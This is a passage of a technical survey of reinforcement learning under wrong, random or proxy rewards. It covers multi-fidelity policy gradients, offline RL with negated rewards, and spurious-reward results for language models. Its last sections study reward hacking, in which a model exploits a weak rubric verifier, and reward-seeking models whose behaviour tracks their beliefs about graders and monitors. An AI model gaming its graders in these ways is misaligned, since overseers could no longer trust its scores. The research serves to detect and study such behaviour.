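A gradient of zero also doesn't mean the policy is good. Suppose a policy lifts the cube with probability $p$, for a reward of 3, and otherwise pushes it, for a reward of 1. If θ is the log-odds of lifting, the gradient is $2p(1-p)$. At $p=0.001$ it is about 0.002, although the policy earns only 1.002 out of a possible 3. Cheap data can make the estimate of this gradient more precise, but they can't make the gradient larger. Because the proxy is kept out of the objective, a good simulator whose reward pointed strongly towards lifting would have no more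 influence on the expected update than a bad one.

### Does the proof cover the algorithm?

The proof assumes the exact best coefficient and the exact cheap mean, whereas the algorithm estimates both. An independent estimate of the cheap mean adds only noise, but estimating $c$ can add bias. If $\hat c$ is the estimate, the correction's average contribution to the learning signal is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat c\,(\bar X^{\text{cheap}}-\hat\mu)\bigr]=\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\hat c,\;\bar X^{\text{cheap}}-\hat\mu\bigr),$$

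where $\bar X^{\text{cheap}}$ is the average over the coupled runs. This is zero if $\hat c$ was fixed before the current runs. Liu, Neary and colleagues instead combine the current batch's correlation and standard deviations, at a weight of 5%, with a running average from earlier updates. The small weight limits the bias but doesn't remove it. Using only the earlier statistics would, though the coefficient would then lag slightly behind the policy.

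They also drop the correction when the current batch shows a negative correlation, but only in tasks where the two environments have the same reward. They reason that a negative estimate there must be noise. With an inverted reward, this would drop the correction when it helps, so a developer who uses the rule has to know which sign to expect.

A larger gap is that the algorithm calculates ρ from the learning signals, which are single numbers, while training uses their gradients. The proof replaces the gradient noise $\sigma^2$ with $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2$, but no lemma in the appendices connects ρ, as calculated from the signals, to the noise in the gradients. The step isn't valid in general, as a small example shows.

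Let the policy lift or push the cube with equal probability, with no baseline. The true rewards are 3 and 1, and the cheap rewards are 1 and 3, an inversion with an offset. Both actions have the same log-probability, ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the learning signals are:

| | Lifting | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Target signal | −2.08 | −0.69 |
| Cheap signal | −0.69 | −2.08 |
| Target gradient | 1.5 | −0.5 |
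| Cheap gradient | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Corrected gradient, $c=+1$ | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The signals have a correlation of −1, so the algorithm would choose $c=+1$, which removes all variance from the corrected signal. But the gradients have a correlation of +1, so adding the cheap gradient's deviation from its mean (−0.5) doubles the target gradient's deviation from its own mean and quadruples the variance of the update. The average update is still correct, at 0.5. The best coefficient for the gradients is −1.

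Real policies are more complicated, and the signal and its gradient may often behave alike. The exact negative of the reward causes no such problem, since it negates both. Still, the theorem's finite-time bound needs the additional assumption that the gradient noise falls when the signal noise does. The long-run result doesn't need this assumption, because it uses only unbiasedness and a limit on the size of the estimate. A developer could avoid the problem by fitting $c$ to the gradients themselves, but this would require computing a separate gradient for each run.

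### Adapting the estimator to PPO

In October 2026, Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues published MFPG-PPO, the version that trained the Franka arm. They state that it targets the variance of the signal before differentiation, so the same gap remains. Most of their changes deal with the weak correlations and unreliable coefficients that come from simply replacing REINFORCE with PPO.

PPO usually learns from short segments of many parallel runs, and a segment need not contain a complete episode. A network called a critic estimates the return to expect from each state. For each step, the algorithm calculates

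$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

which is positive if the step went better than the critic $V$ predicted. A weighted sum of these terms over the following steps gives the advantage, which takes the place of "return minus baseline". The learning signal is now the advantage times the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, with PPO's clipping.

To keep the coupled runs close together, MFPG-PPO resets each coupled cheap run to a recorded target state at regular intervals. For the simulated walking robots, it does this every 24 steps. For the arm, the simulator replays each real 60-step episode as three 20-step segments, each starting from the robot's measured state at that point. If one run of a pair ends early, the algorithm ignores the other's remaining steps until the next reset.

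MFPG-PPO trains separate critics for the target runs, the coupled cheap runs and the independent cheap runs, because the three visit different states. On the arm, the algorithm also joins the three simulated segments when it calculates advantages, so that these include rewards as far into the future as the advantages from the real episode do. It never trains a critic across a join, because the jump in state there was not caused by an action.

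The coefficient can be fitted to individual steps or to whole episodes. Fitting to steps provides many more pairs but misses relationships between different steps. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues give an example with two-step episodes in which the cheap environment produces the same two signals as the target in the opposite order. The signals at each step are unrelated, so fitting to steps gives $c=0$, but their sums over the episode are identical, so fitting to episodes gives $c=-1$ and removes all the noise.

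The arm had a milder form of this problem, because the policy tended to grasp the cube earlier in simulation than in reality. The correlation between individual steps was about 0.17, enough to remove 3% of the variance, while the correlation between episode sums was about 0.6, enough to remove 36%. They therefore used episode sums for the arm, even though each update had only four pairs. They used individual steps for the walking robots, whose feet struck the ground at similar times in both simulators.

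### Switching the correction off

With so few pairs, the estimate of $c$ may be badly wrong, so MFPG-PPO applies the correction only if it passes two checks. Otherwise, it sets $c=0$ and trains on target data alone.

One check requires evidence of a correlation at 90% confidence. For the walking robots, the program resamples the pairs many times, refits $c$ each time, and requires the resulting interval to exclude zero. The arm has only four pairs per update, too few for resampling, so the program instead applies artanh to each update's correlation, which makes the estimates roughly normal, and averages up to four recent updates. With four updates, the interval on the transformed scale is the average ±0.82, so four equal correlations would pass only if their absolute value exceeded about 0.68. A negative correlation can also pass, so this check doesn't rule out an inverted reward.

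The other check requires the corrected signals to have a lower sample variance than the uncorrected ones. It catches coefficients that are much too large, but it can't detect noise or bias in the cheap mean $\hat\mu$. Every corrected signal in the comparison contains the same $\hat\mu$, and subtracting the same number from all of them doesn't change their variance.

Both checks use the same runs they decide about, so they can add a little bias. PPO's estimate is already biased because its advantages depend on an imperfect critic. The convergence theorem requires an unbiased target estimate, and Liu, Neary and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't extend to methods like PPO. MFPG-PPO has no comparable guarantee.

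### The bias that resetting can add

MFPG-PPO resets the coupled cheap runs to target states but lets the independent ones evolve freely. If the two groups visit different states, their average signals may differ, and the expected update shifts by

$$c\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta X^{\text{coupled}}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta X^{\text{independent}}\bigr]\Bigr).$$

More data doesn't reduce this bias. The proxy reward can affect the expected update only through this bias, since both terms contain the proxy reward. In principle, a wrong reward alone doesn't cause the bias, because with correct dynamics the two groups visit the same distribution of states. When the dynamics are also wrong, the proxy can push the policy in its own direction, more strongly as $c$ grows.

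Resetting the independent runs to the same target states would remove the bias but weaken the correction. Suppose the target signal has a variance of 10, of which 6 comes from which states the few target segments happened to start in and 4 from what happened afterwards. With a perfect simulator, freely evolving runs estimate the average signal over all starting states, so the correction can remove all 10. Runs reset to the recorded states estimate the average for those states only, so the correction can then remove only the 4, whatever the value of $c$. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues prove this in general and accept the possible bias from not resetting. In the REINFORCE version, resetting during a run had been optional, and Liu, Neary and colleagues left it out after it helped in one test and hurt in another.

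### Dividing a budget between the environments

Simulation isn't always free. An accurate simulator may serve as the target environment and a cruder one as the cheap environment, in which case both take computing time. A variant of MFPG-PPO divides a fixed budget between them before each update. If a target run costs $w_t$ and a cheap run $w_c$, the variance is lowest when the number of cheap runs per target run is

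$$\nu^*=\max\left\{1,\;\sqrt{\frac{w_t}{w_c}\cdot\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right\}.$$

This count includes the coupled runs, which in this variant also contribute to the cheap mean. The table applies the formula to a budget equal to 100 target runs, where each target run uses as much of the budget as ten cheap runs.

| Size of ρ | Cheap runs per target run | Target runs | Variance compared with 100 target runs |
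|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 91 | 10% higher |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 85 | 5% higher |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 76 | 12% lower |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 60 | 48% lower |

At this price ratio, the developer would do better to spend everything on target runs unless the correlation exceeds about 0.58 in absolute value. The variant still always makes at least one coupled cheap run per target run, because it could not otherwise detect an improvement in the correlation. When the formula gives exactly one, the variant switches the correction off and trains on the target runs alone.

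The formula assumes that coupled and independent cheap runs have the same distribution, but resetting can make their distributions differ. For the walking robots, the program also estimates ρ from individual steps, although ρ in the formula is the correlation between whole segments. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore claim that the split is optimal only for the idealized problem.

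## Wrong rewards that still produce good scores

Multi-fidelity policy gradients can work despite wrong rewards in the auxiliary data because runs in the target environment still provide the true reward. In some experiments, however, policies performed well even though every reward in their training was wrong. The useful information must then come from elsewhere, such as the choice of behaviour in a fixed dataset or what a language model learned before reinforcement learning.

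### Recordings with the wrong reward

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded steps, with no new trials. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tests how much the recorded reward matters by training policies on the true reward and on three replacements: zero for every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the negative of the true reward. It uses 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark. The datasets cover three simulated robots (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah" whose episodes never end early), and for each robot the recorded behaviour ranges from random to expert.

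The experiments compared five algorithms. Two of them, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic, meaning they assume the worst about actions missing from the data. IQL and CQL are popular with practitioners, and the decision transformer predicts the actions that go with a requested return. The table shows how many of a maximum 1,000 steps some of the policies stayed upright, averaged over ten training runs.

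| Dataset | Algorithm | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | ATAC | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Hopper, medium | ATAC | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, mixed | ATAC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 905 | 909 | 910 |
| Walker, medium | ATAC | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker, medium | IQL | 930 | 517 | 831 | 977 | 739 |
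| Walker, medium | CQL | 991 | 130 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

In the medium hopper data, the recorded robots fell after 457 steps on average. The policies ATAC trained with each of the wrong rewards lasted more than twice as long, and longer than those it trained with the true reward.

Part of this advantage comes from deleting the recorded falls, which Li and colleagues did before training on a wrong reward. On the random hopper data, the deletion alone raised ATAC's result with the true reward from 79 to 567 steps. It also explains most of CQL's apparent sensitivity to the reward on the walker, because CQL did almost as badly with the true reward once the falls were deleted.

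The hopper's true reward is 1 for each upright step, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort, so staying upright earns only part of it. On the mixed hopper data, ATAC's policies stayed upright for over 900 steps when trained on wrong rewards, but policies trained on wrong rewards generally scored lower there than those trained on the true one. On most of the half-cheetah datasets, policies trained on wrong rewards did no better than the recorded behaviour.

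The true reward also influenced these experiments indirectly, through tuning. For each dataset and reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of every algorithm except the decision transformer, and kept the one with the best true score. Each setting had only two tuning runs, so a setting sometimes won by luck. In one case, PSPI's policies stayed upright for 925 steps during tuning but only 546 in the ten new runs.

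### How pessimism keeps a policy near the data

A pessimistic algorithm behaves roughly as if it trained on

$$\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}[(s,a)\text{ is missing from the data}],$$

where λ is a large penalty. Suppose the negated reward gives the hopper −1 for every upright step, and the discount is 0.99. Staying upright forever is then worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. In ordinary training with new trials, the agent would learn to fall immediately, as with the negative offset for a walking robot.

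The falls are missing from the offline data, so the algorithm has no evidence that falling would help. Li and colleagues let ATAC and PSPI lower their value estimates to as little as −200 here, twice the return from receiving the worst reward forever. If pessimism lowers the value of unseen states close to that limit, staying upright at −100 looks better than falling. Leaving the falls in the data would remove this protection, because falling would count as familiar behaviour.

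Pessimism also takes account of later steps, unlike behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to repeat the recorded actions. Suppose an engineer stops the recording whenever the robot leans too far. Behaviour cloning will copy the leaning steps as often as they occur in the data. A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to the states where the recordings stop, passes that value back to the steps that led there, and so avoids leaning.

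Li and colleagues prove that, if the data cover everything the best policy does, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes the recorded reward among policies that stay within the data. The algorithm still uses the wrong reward to choose among those policies, so pessimism is enough only if every policy it could choose is good.

### Which datasets make a wrong reward harmless

Li and colleagues call a dataset positively biased if a policy that stays within the data and maximizes any of the wrong rewards still gets nearly the best true return. Data recorded from an optimal policy have this property because the only way to stay within them is to follow that policy. On the walker and half-cheetah expert data, all five algorithms reached expert-level scores with wrong rewards. The guarantee can fail if the expert occasionally makes bad choices, because the data then include those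 choices.

Another source of positive bias is that good runs often last longer. In the medium hopper data, a run's score is almost proportional to its length, so a policy that stays within the data for as long as possible also scores highly, even if the recorded behaviour isn't good.

Tasks with a goal can have a similar bias even though a good run is short. Li and colleagues recorded 110 runs for each of 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. For each task, a script controlled the arm undisturbed in ten runs and with random noise in the other 100. They marked success as a permanent end state and cut off failed runs after 500 steps. With a negated reward of up to 1 per step and their discount of 0.998, wandering for 500 steps can earn about 316. A pessimistic algorithm may value the unknown future after the cut-off at −1,000, which is worth −367 at the start. Wandering then totals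 about −51, which is worse than reaching the goal, worth at least 0.

ATAC and PSPI generally matched or beat behaviour cloning on these tasks with wrong rewards, and clearly beat it on pushing, reaching and inserting a peg. This robustness came partly from how Li and colleagues prepared the data. The original Meta-World environment doesn't mark success as an end state, so every run has the same length and there is generally no length bias.

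More varied data can make the reward more important. The mixed hopper and walker data come from many policies, so a new policy can stay close to the data in many ways, and the reward has to distinguish the good ones from the bad. In one half-cheetah dataset, the recorded runs all have the same length but their scores range from 0 to nearly 100. Policies trained on it performed worse the more the reward differed from the true one. Even the correct reward may fail if a dataset is biased against what the designer wants, because pessimism keeps the policy close to the wrong behaviour.

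To estimate the bias of a dataset, Li and colleagues train one policy on each wrong reward and calculate

$$\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}},$$

where $J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible true return and the other terms are the true returns of the three policies. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three earns 80, the estimate is 5. If the worst earns 20, it is 1.25. When the estimate is high, a good score on that dataset says little about whether an algorithm can use a reward.

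### Giving unlabelled data a reward of zero

Developers often have a few recordings with rewards and many without. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2022) fills in each missing reward with the lowest possible value. If rewards are never negative, this means labelling every step without a reward as zero. The added steps reduce the penalty for rarely seen actions but bias the estimated reward downwards.

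A small calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose a robot needs nine steps to approach a cube, each with reward 0, and one step to lift it, with reward 1. The algorithm subtracts $0.3/\sqrt n$ for an action that appears $n$ times in its training data. Standing still has reward 0 and is well covered by the data. Rewards are not discounted. The labelled data contain each of the ten steps four times.

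| Data | Estimated reward for lifting | Total penalty | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled only | 1 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Plus 96 unlabelled copies of each approach step | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Plus 96 unlabelled copies of all ten steps | 0.04 | 0.30 | −0.26 |

With the labelled data alone, the robot would stand still. Adding unlabelled approach steps lowers the penalty enough to make the lift worthwhile, and their zero reward is correct. Adding unlabelled lifts lowers the penalty a little further but nearly erases the reward for lifting, so the robot would stand still again. Zero labels therefore work best when the unlabelled data contain few rewarded steps. Zero can also be the wrong label. In Li and colleagues' version of Meta-World, true rewards lie between −1 and 0, so a zero label would give a step the highest possible reward.

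### Random and incorrect rewards in language models

Language models can also improve without an informative reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, for 300 steps. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training. Shao and colleagues then replaced the usual check of the answer with other rules:

| Reward | A response receives 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
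|---|---|---|
| True | its answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a virtual coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains an answer in a box | 13.8 |

A random reward has a Youden's index $J$ of zero, so the equation for verifier errors predicts no tendency to improve. The incorrect reward is never given for a right answer, so its $J$ is negative and the equation predicts collapse. However, the equation describes the training questions, and MATH-500 contains different ones. The model could become worse at the training questions and still learn a habit that helps on other questions. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the incorrect reward often reinforced mostly sound reasoning. The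 incorrect reward also required an answer that the checker could read.

The results depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with the incorrect reward. The Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random and incorrect rewards, and OLMo2-7B improved significantly only with the true reward.

The results also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with the true reward and 10.2 with the random one. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, the true reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

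### The habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions and then makes up the program's output, because it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python. It got 60.9% of these right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share containing Python to as much as 95.6%.

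If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, the shift toward Python would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to about 59.5%. That increase of about 10 points is roughly half of the actual 21.4-point gain, so the responses must also have improved in other ways. The estimate is rough because the questions on which the model switched to Python may differ from those on which it already used Python.

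Prompting can encourage the coding habit without any training. When Shao and colleagues made every response begin by announcing the use of Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell by 21.6. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards given only to responses without Python. The format reward then no longer helped. The incorrect reward still helped as much as before on MATH-500, though less on harder tests, so the coding habit can't explain all of the gains.

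*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. If the baseline prompt is poorly chosen, an increase after reinforcement learning may mostly reflect a better response format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt containing a few worked examples, which requires no training.

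### Can clipping turn noise into a signal?

Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards strengthen existing habits through clipping, which GRPO applies to each token (a word or part of a word). Let $u$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and let clipping begin at $1\pm\epsilon$. Above $1+\epsilon$, clipping removes the updates that would raise the probability further but keeps those that would lower it. Below $1-\epsilon$, it does the reverse. Random rewards produce positive and negative scores that cancel on average, so without clipping the expected gradient is zero. With clipping, it is the average of

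$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla_\theta u & \text{if } u<1-\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon\le u\le 1+\epsilon\\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta u & \text{if } u>1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

over the model's tokens, where μ > 0 depends on the typical size of the scores.

Clipping pulls probabilities back towards their old values, but it doesn't affect all tokens equally. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pulls it down. A token with probability 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Clipping therefore holds back increases for rare tokens more often than for common ones, and over many updates the model may concentrate on what it already tends to write.

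The experiments gave mixed support for clipping as the explanation. With clipping, random rewards raised the score by about 21 points and made Python more common. Shao and colleagues then removed the effect of clipping in three ways and found no reliable improvement over 650 steps. Two changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced one update instead of eight, which also meant far fewer updates. The third switched clipping off and kept the number of updates the same, but some of those runs reached high scores. Shao and colleagues presented clipping as a hypothesis in 2025 and as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

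Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with similar settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and got the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, and some runs with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model, and they calculated that the raw training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They concluded that clipping was too weak to explain the gains.

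The improvement without clipping is stronger evidence than the calculation that clipping isn't necessary. With random rewards, the raw signal averages zero, so its size measures noise. A correction one seventeenth as large that always pointed in the same direction would overtake the accumulated noise after about 17², or 289, updates, and a run of 300 steps at eight updates per step has 2,400. The real correction may be smaller or vary in direction, but comparing sizes alone can't rule out that it matters.

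*TR-ICRL* (2026) involved no clipping because it left the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged. Instead, it put messages about rewards into the prompt and let the model revise its answers. True messages worked better than misleading ones, but both beat the plain baseline. The paper suggests that on questions the model always gets wrong, a message that the answer is wrong is correct by accident and prompts the model to reconsider.

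### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models gain from random rewards because fewer of their responses are wrong and could receive a reward by mistake. For a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ right ones, they define the expected damage as the loss of the score that the right responses would have received under a perfect verifier. It equals

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

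With 16 responses, the expected damage is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if either two or 14 are right. This equals the total score that a perfect verifier would have given the right responses, so on average random rewards give them no advantage in any group. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for a model that is usually right, but it doesn't explain how random rewards could improve the model.

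In their experiments, the results depended on the model and the training questions. Without clipping, random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from a stronger reasoning model from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became so large that accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, the same model made comparable gains. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. On harder training questions from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress, while two stronger models improved at first.

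Chen and colleagues conclude that memorized test questions can't explain the gains. But they report that both the original Llama and the stronger model that taught it had seen parts of MATH-500, so the Llama result doesn't rule out memorization. The smaller Qwen model's failure shows only that having seen the questions isn't enough for a large gain.

### Evidence for memorized answers

There is direct evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included MATH-500 questions. Gupta and Joshi quote a test in which the model completed 54.60% of partly hidden questions correctly, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. It is unclear whether random and incorrect rewards help the model recall the answers.

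Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, measured perplexity during training with incorrect rewards. Perplexity is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the right answers to MATH-500 questions became more predictable as training went on, but the text as a whole became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. On LiveMathBench, a newer test that Yan and colleagues used as an uncontaminated comparison, Qwen's perplexity stayed high throughout.

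They then copied the internal activity of the trained Qwen model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked whether this restored the right answers. Copying worked well up to layer 20 but suddenly stopped working at layer 21. From this and other tests, they concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of an answer and that later layers adapt to it. Strengthening or weakening certain units in these layers raised or lowered performance on contaminated questions. The same procedure had little effect in Llama.

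These tests show where training changed the model, but they are weaker evidence that the change is recall. Yan and colleagues treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which would also include questions solved through a better format or more Python. Their comparison with LiveMathBench is more direct. Scores there rose only slightly, and the same questions improved with correct, incorrect and random rewards. They attribute that small gain to better formatting and existing skills, not to memory.

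### Random rewards on new problems

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated arithmetic problems to avoid memorized questions. They trained checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training. The checkpoint from the end of pre-training on general text solved 2.5% of the problems. True rewards raised its score by 79.5 points on average, and random rewards by only 4.3. A checkpoint with a little further training on more specialized data started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by 26.8 points on average.

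The runs behind this average varied widely. Four of the eight ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four contributed little to the gain. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

Such variation can raise average accuracy even if the random updates favor no direction. Suppose a model starts at 13.5%, and random updates either raise or lower the log-odds of a right answer by 2, with equal probability. Its accuracy ends at 54% or 2%, for an average of 28%. A model that starts at 80% would end at 97% or 35%, for an average of 66%. In this simplified example, random updates help weak models on average and hurt strong ones, so a gain in the average doesn't require any hidden signal.

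To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it learns from, Mao and colleagues saved responses from two checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from after further training. They then trained each checkpoint on both sets of responses, using the same random rewards for each set and running each combination 16 times.

| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
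|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

For each set of responses, the later checkpoint gained more, even though the same right and wrong responses were rewarded by chance for both. The starting model therefore affects the gain, and the number of wrong responses rewarded by mistake can't explain the difference between the checkpoints.

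Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the entire prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

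The instruction evidently matters, but the experiment doesn't show which part of it does. The model may have learned to reason more carefully, or just to put its answer where the checker reads it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could be superficial. The 68.5% figure is also the best of 32 runs. A developer without the right answers couldn't pick out that run, and could expect only the average gain.

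None of these explanations covers all the results. Memorized answers can't explain gains on newly generated arithmetic, though they may account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Clipping isn't necessary for a gain, but it may make one more reliable in some setups. The starting model's strength matters, but its accuracy alone doesn't predict how much it will improve. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues (2025) in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. Researchers still dispute how much of the original 21.4-point gain comes from each cause.

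### Control runs with altered rewards

A high score after training therefore doesn't show that the reward was informative. To test that, a developer has to change the reward while keeping the data, algorithm, number of updates and test the same. The lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such comparisons as a routine check, along with tests on different model families. The experiments above suggest these controls:

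| Control | What remains | If the score is still high |
|---|---|---|
| No training, with several prompts | The model and the test | Training may not be necessary |
| Zero reward | The data, pessimism and any other penalties | One of these is enough |
| Random reward | The same, plus noisy updates and clipping | The score doesn't depend on which responses earned a reward |
| Negated reward | The same events with the opposite reward | The score doesn't depend on the direction of the reward |

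The zero reward is most useful offline, where pessimism still shapes the policy. In GRPO, a model trained on identical rewards doesn't change unless there is another penalty, so a random reward is the better comparison. It should accept about the same share of responses as the true reward, because that share affects the size of the scores. Shao and colleagues found that acceptance rates from 0.1% to 70% eventually led to similar gains, but at different speeds, so the acceptance rate matters when training is short.

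A negated reward should reverse the ranking of right and wrong responses. The incorrect reward of Shao and colleagues doesn't quite do this, because it also leaves most wrong answers unrewarded. For the same reason, a run with incorrect answer keys isn't a substitute for one with a negated reward.

The difference between the true-reward and random-reward runs estimates what the reward added. This was 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, and 79.5 − 4.3 = 75.2 points for OLMo-2 at the end of pre-training on the new arithmetic problems. But a small difference doesn't prove that the model can learn little from the true reward. With true rewards, Qwen's use of Python eventually fell again as its solutions in ordinary language improved. This didn't happen with random rewards. A harder test or a longer run might have shown a larger difference.

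Each control needs enough runs to estimate an average, especially with random rewards. Developers should use the same settings for every reward or put equal effort into tuning each one, and they should not choose the best run by its score on the final test. The controls should cover several model families, since a reward that makes no difference for Qwen may matter a great deal for OLMo. At least one test should use newly generated problems or questions written after the model's training cutoff.

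The same reasoning applies to simulators. If multi-fidelity policy gradients learn faster with a negated auxiliary reward than with target data alone, part of the benefit may come from the policy's action probabilities. Two more runs, one with a constant auxiliary reward and one with a random one, would show how much of it comes from the reward.

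## Testing whether a policy relies on the proxy reward

Control runs with altered rewards show whether a reward mattered to training, but not what the finished policy responds to. A policy relies on the proxy if, with the true objective held fixed, its behaviour would change when the proxy or its beliefs about the proxy changed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) similarly defines a language model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. A grader can be any automatic process that scores the model, including an evaluation or a monitor in deployment.

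Training scores can't show whether a policy relies on the proxy reward when the proxy and true rewards agree. Suppose one policy always takes the action with the highest true reward, and another always takes the action with the highest proxy reward. Whenever both rewards favour the same action, the policies act alike and receive the same updates, so more situations of this kind would not tell them apart. Situations where the rewards favour different actions would, but training on the proxy reward there reinforces the wrong policy.

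### Tracking a stronger reward

A developer can score the policy with a better reward that isn't used in training and check whether it disagrees with the proxy. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* for a model that answered open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that a verifier model judged the response to have met.

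They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO four times, using a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each domain. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the responses against the same rubrics, for evaluation only. Because the questions and rubrics were the same, any difference between the verifier's score and the panel's came from the judging.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues found the criteria that the verifier now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated

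$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N},$$

where $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the verifier newly accepted it, and $U$ is 1 if all three panel judges rejected it. The agreement figures in the table come from responses written before training.

| Domain | Verifier | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
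| Medical | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training. Wrongly credited criteria also increased in the same way for larger Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

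The exploitation rate can also rise because the policy has few real improvements left to make, which is less worrying. Suppose the policy gains 60 real improvements and 40 false credits between one pair of checks, then 20 real improvements and 40 false credits between a later pair. The rate rises from 40% to 67%, although false credits have not become more frequent. The difference between the training reward and the panel's score is therefore important evidence, because it shows that false credits accumulated instead of replacing one another.

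The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the kinds of mistake were almost the same. In 36.0% of 53,447 cases, the response met only some parts of a criterion with several parts. In another 34.6%, the verifier credited something the response didn't say, and in 29.4% it accepted something only loosely related. These proportions barely changed during training.

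Panels of this size are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses per question, and measured how probable the policy found each response with and without the rubric. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the signal is

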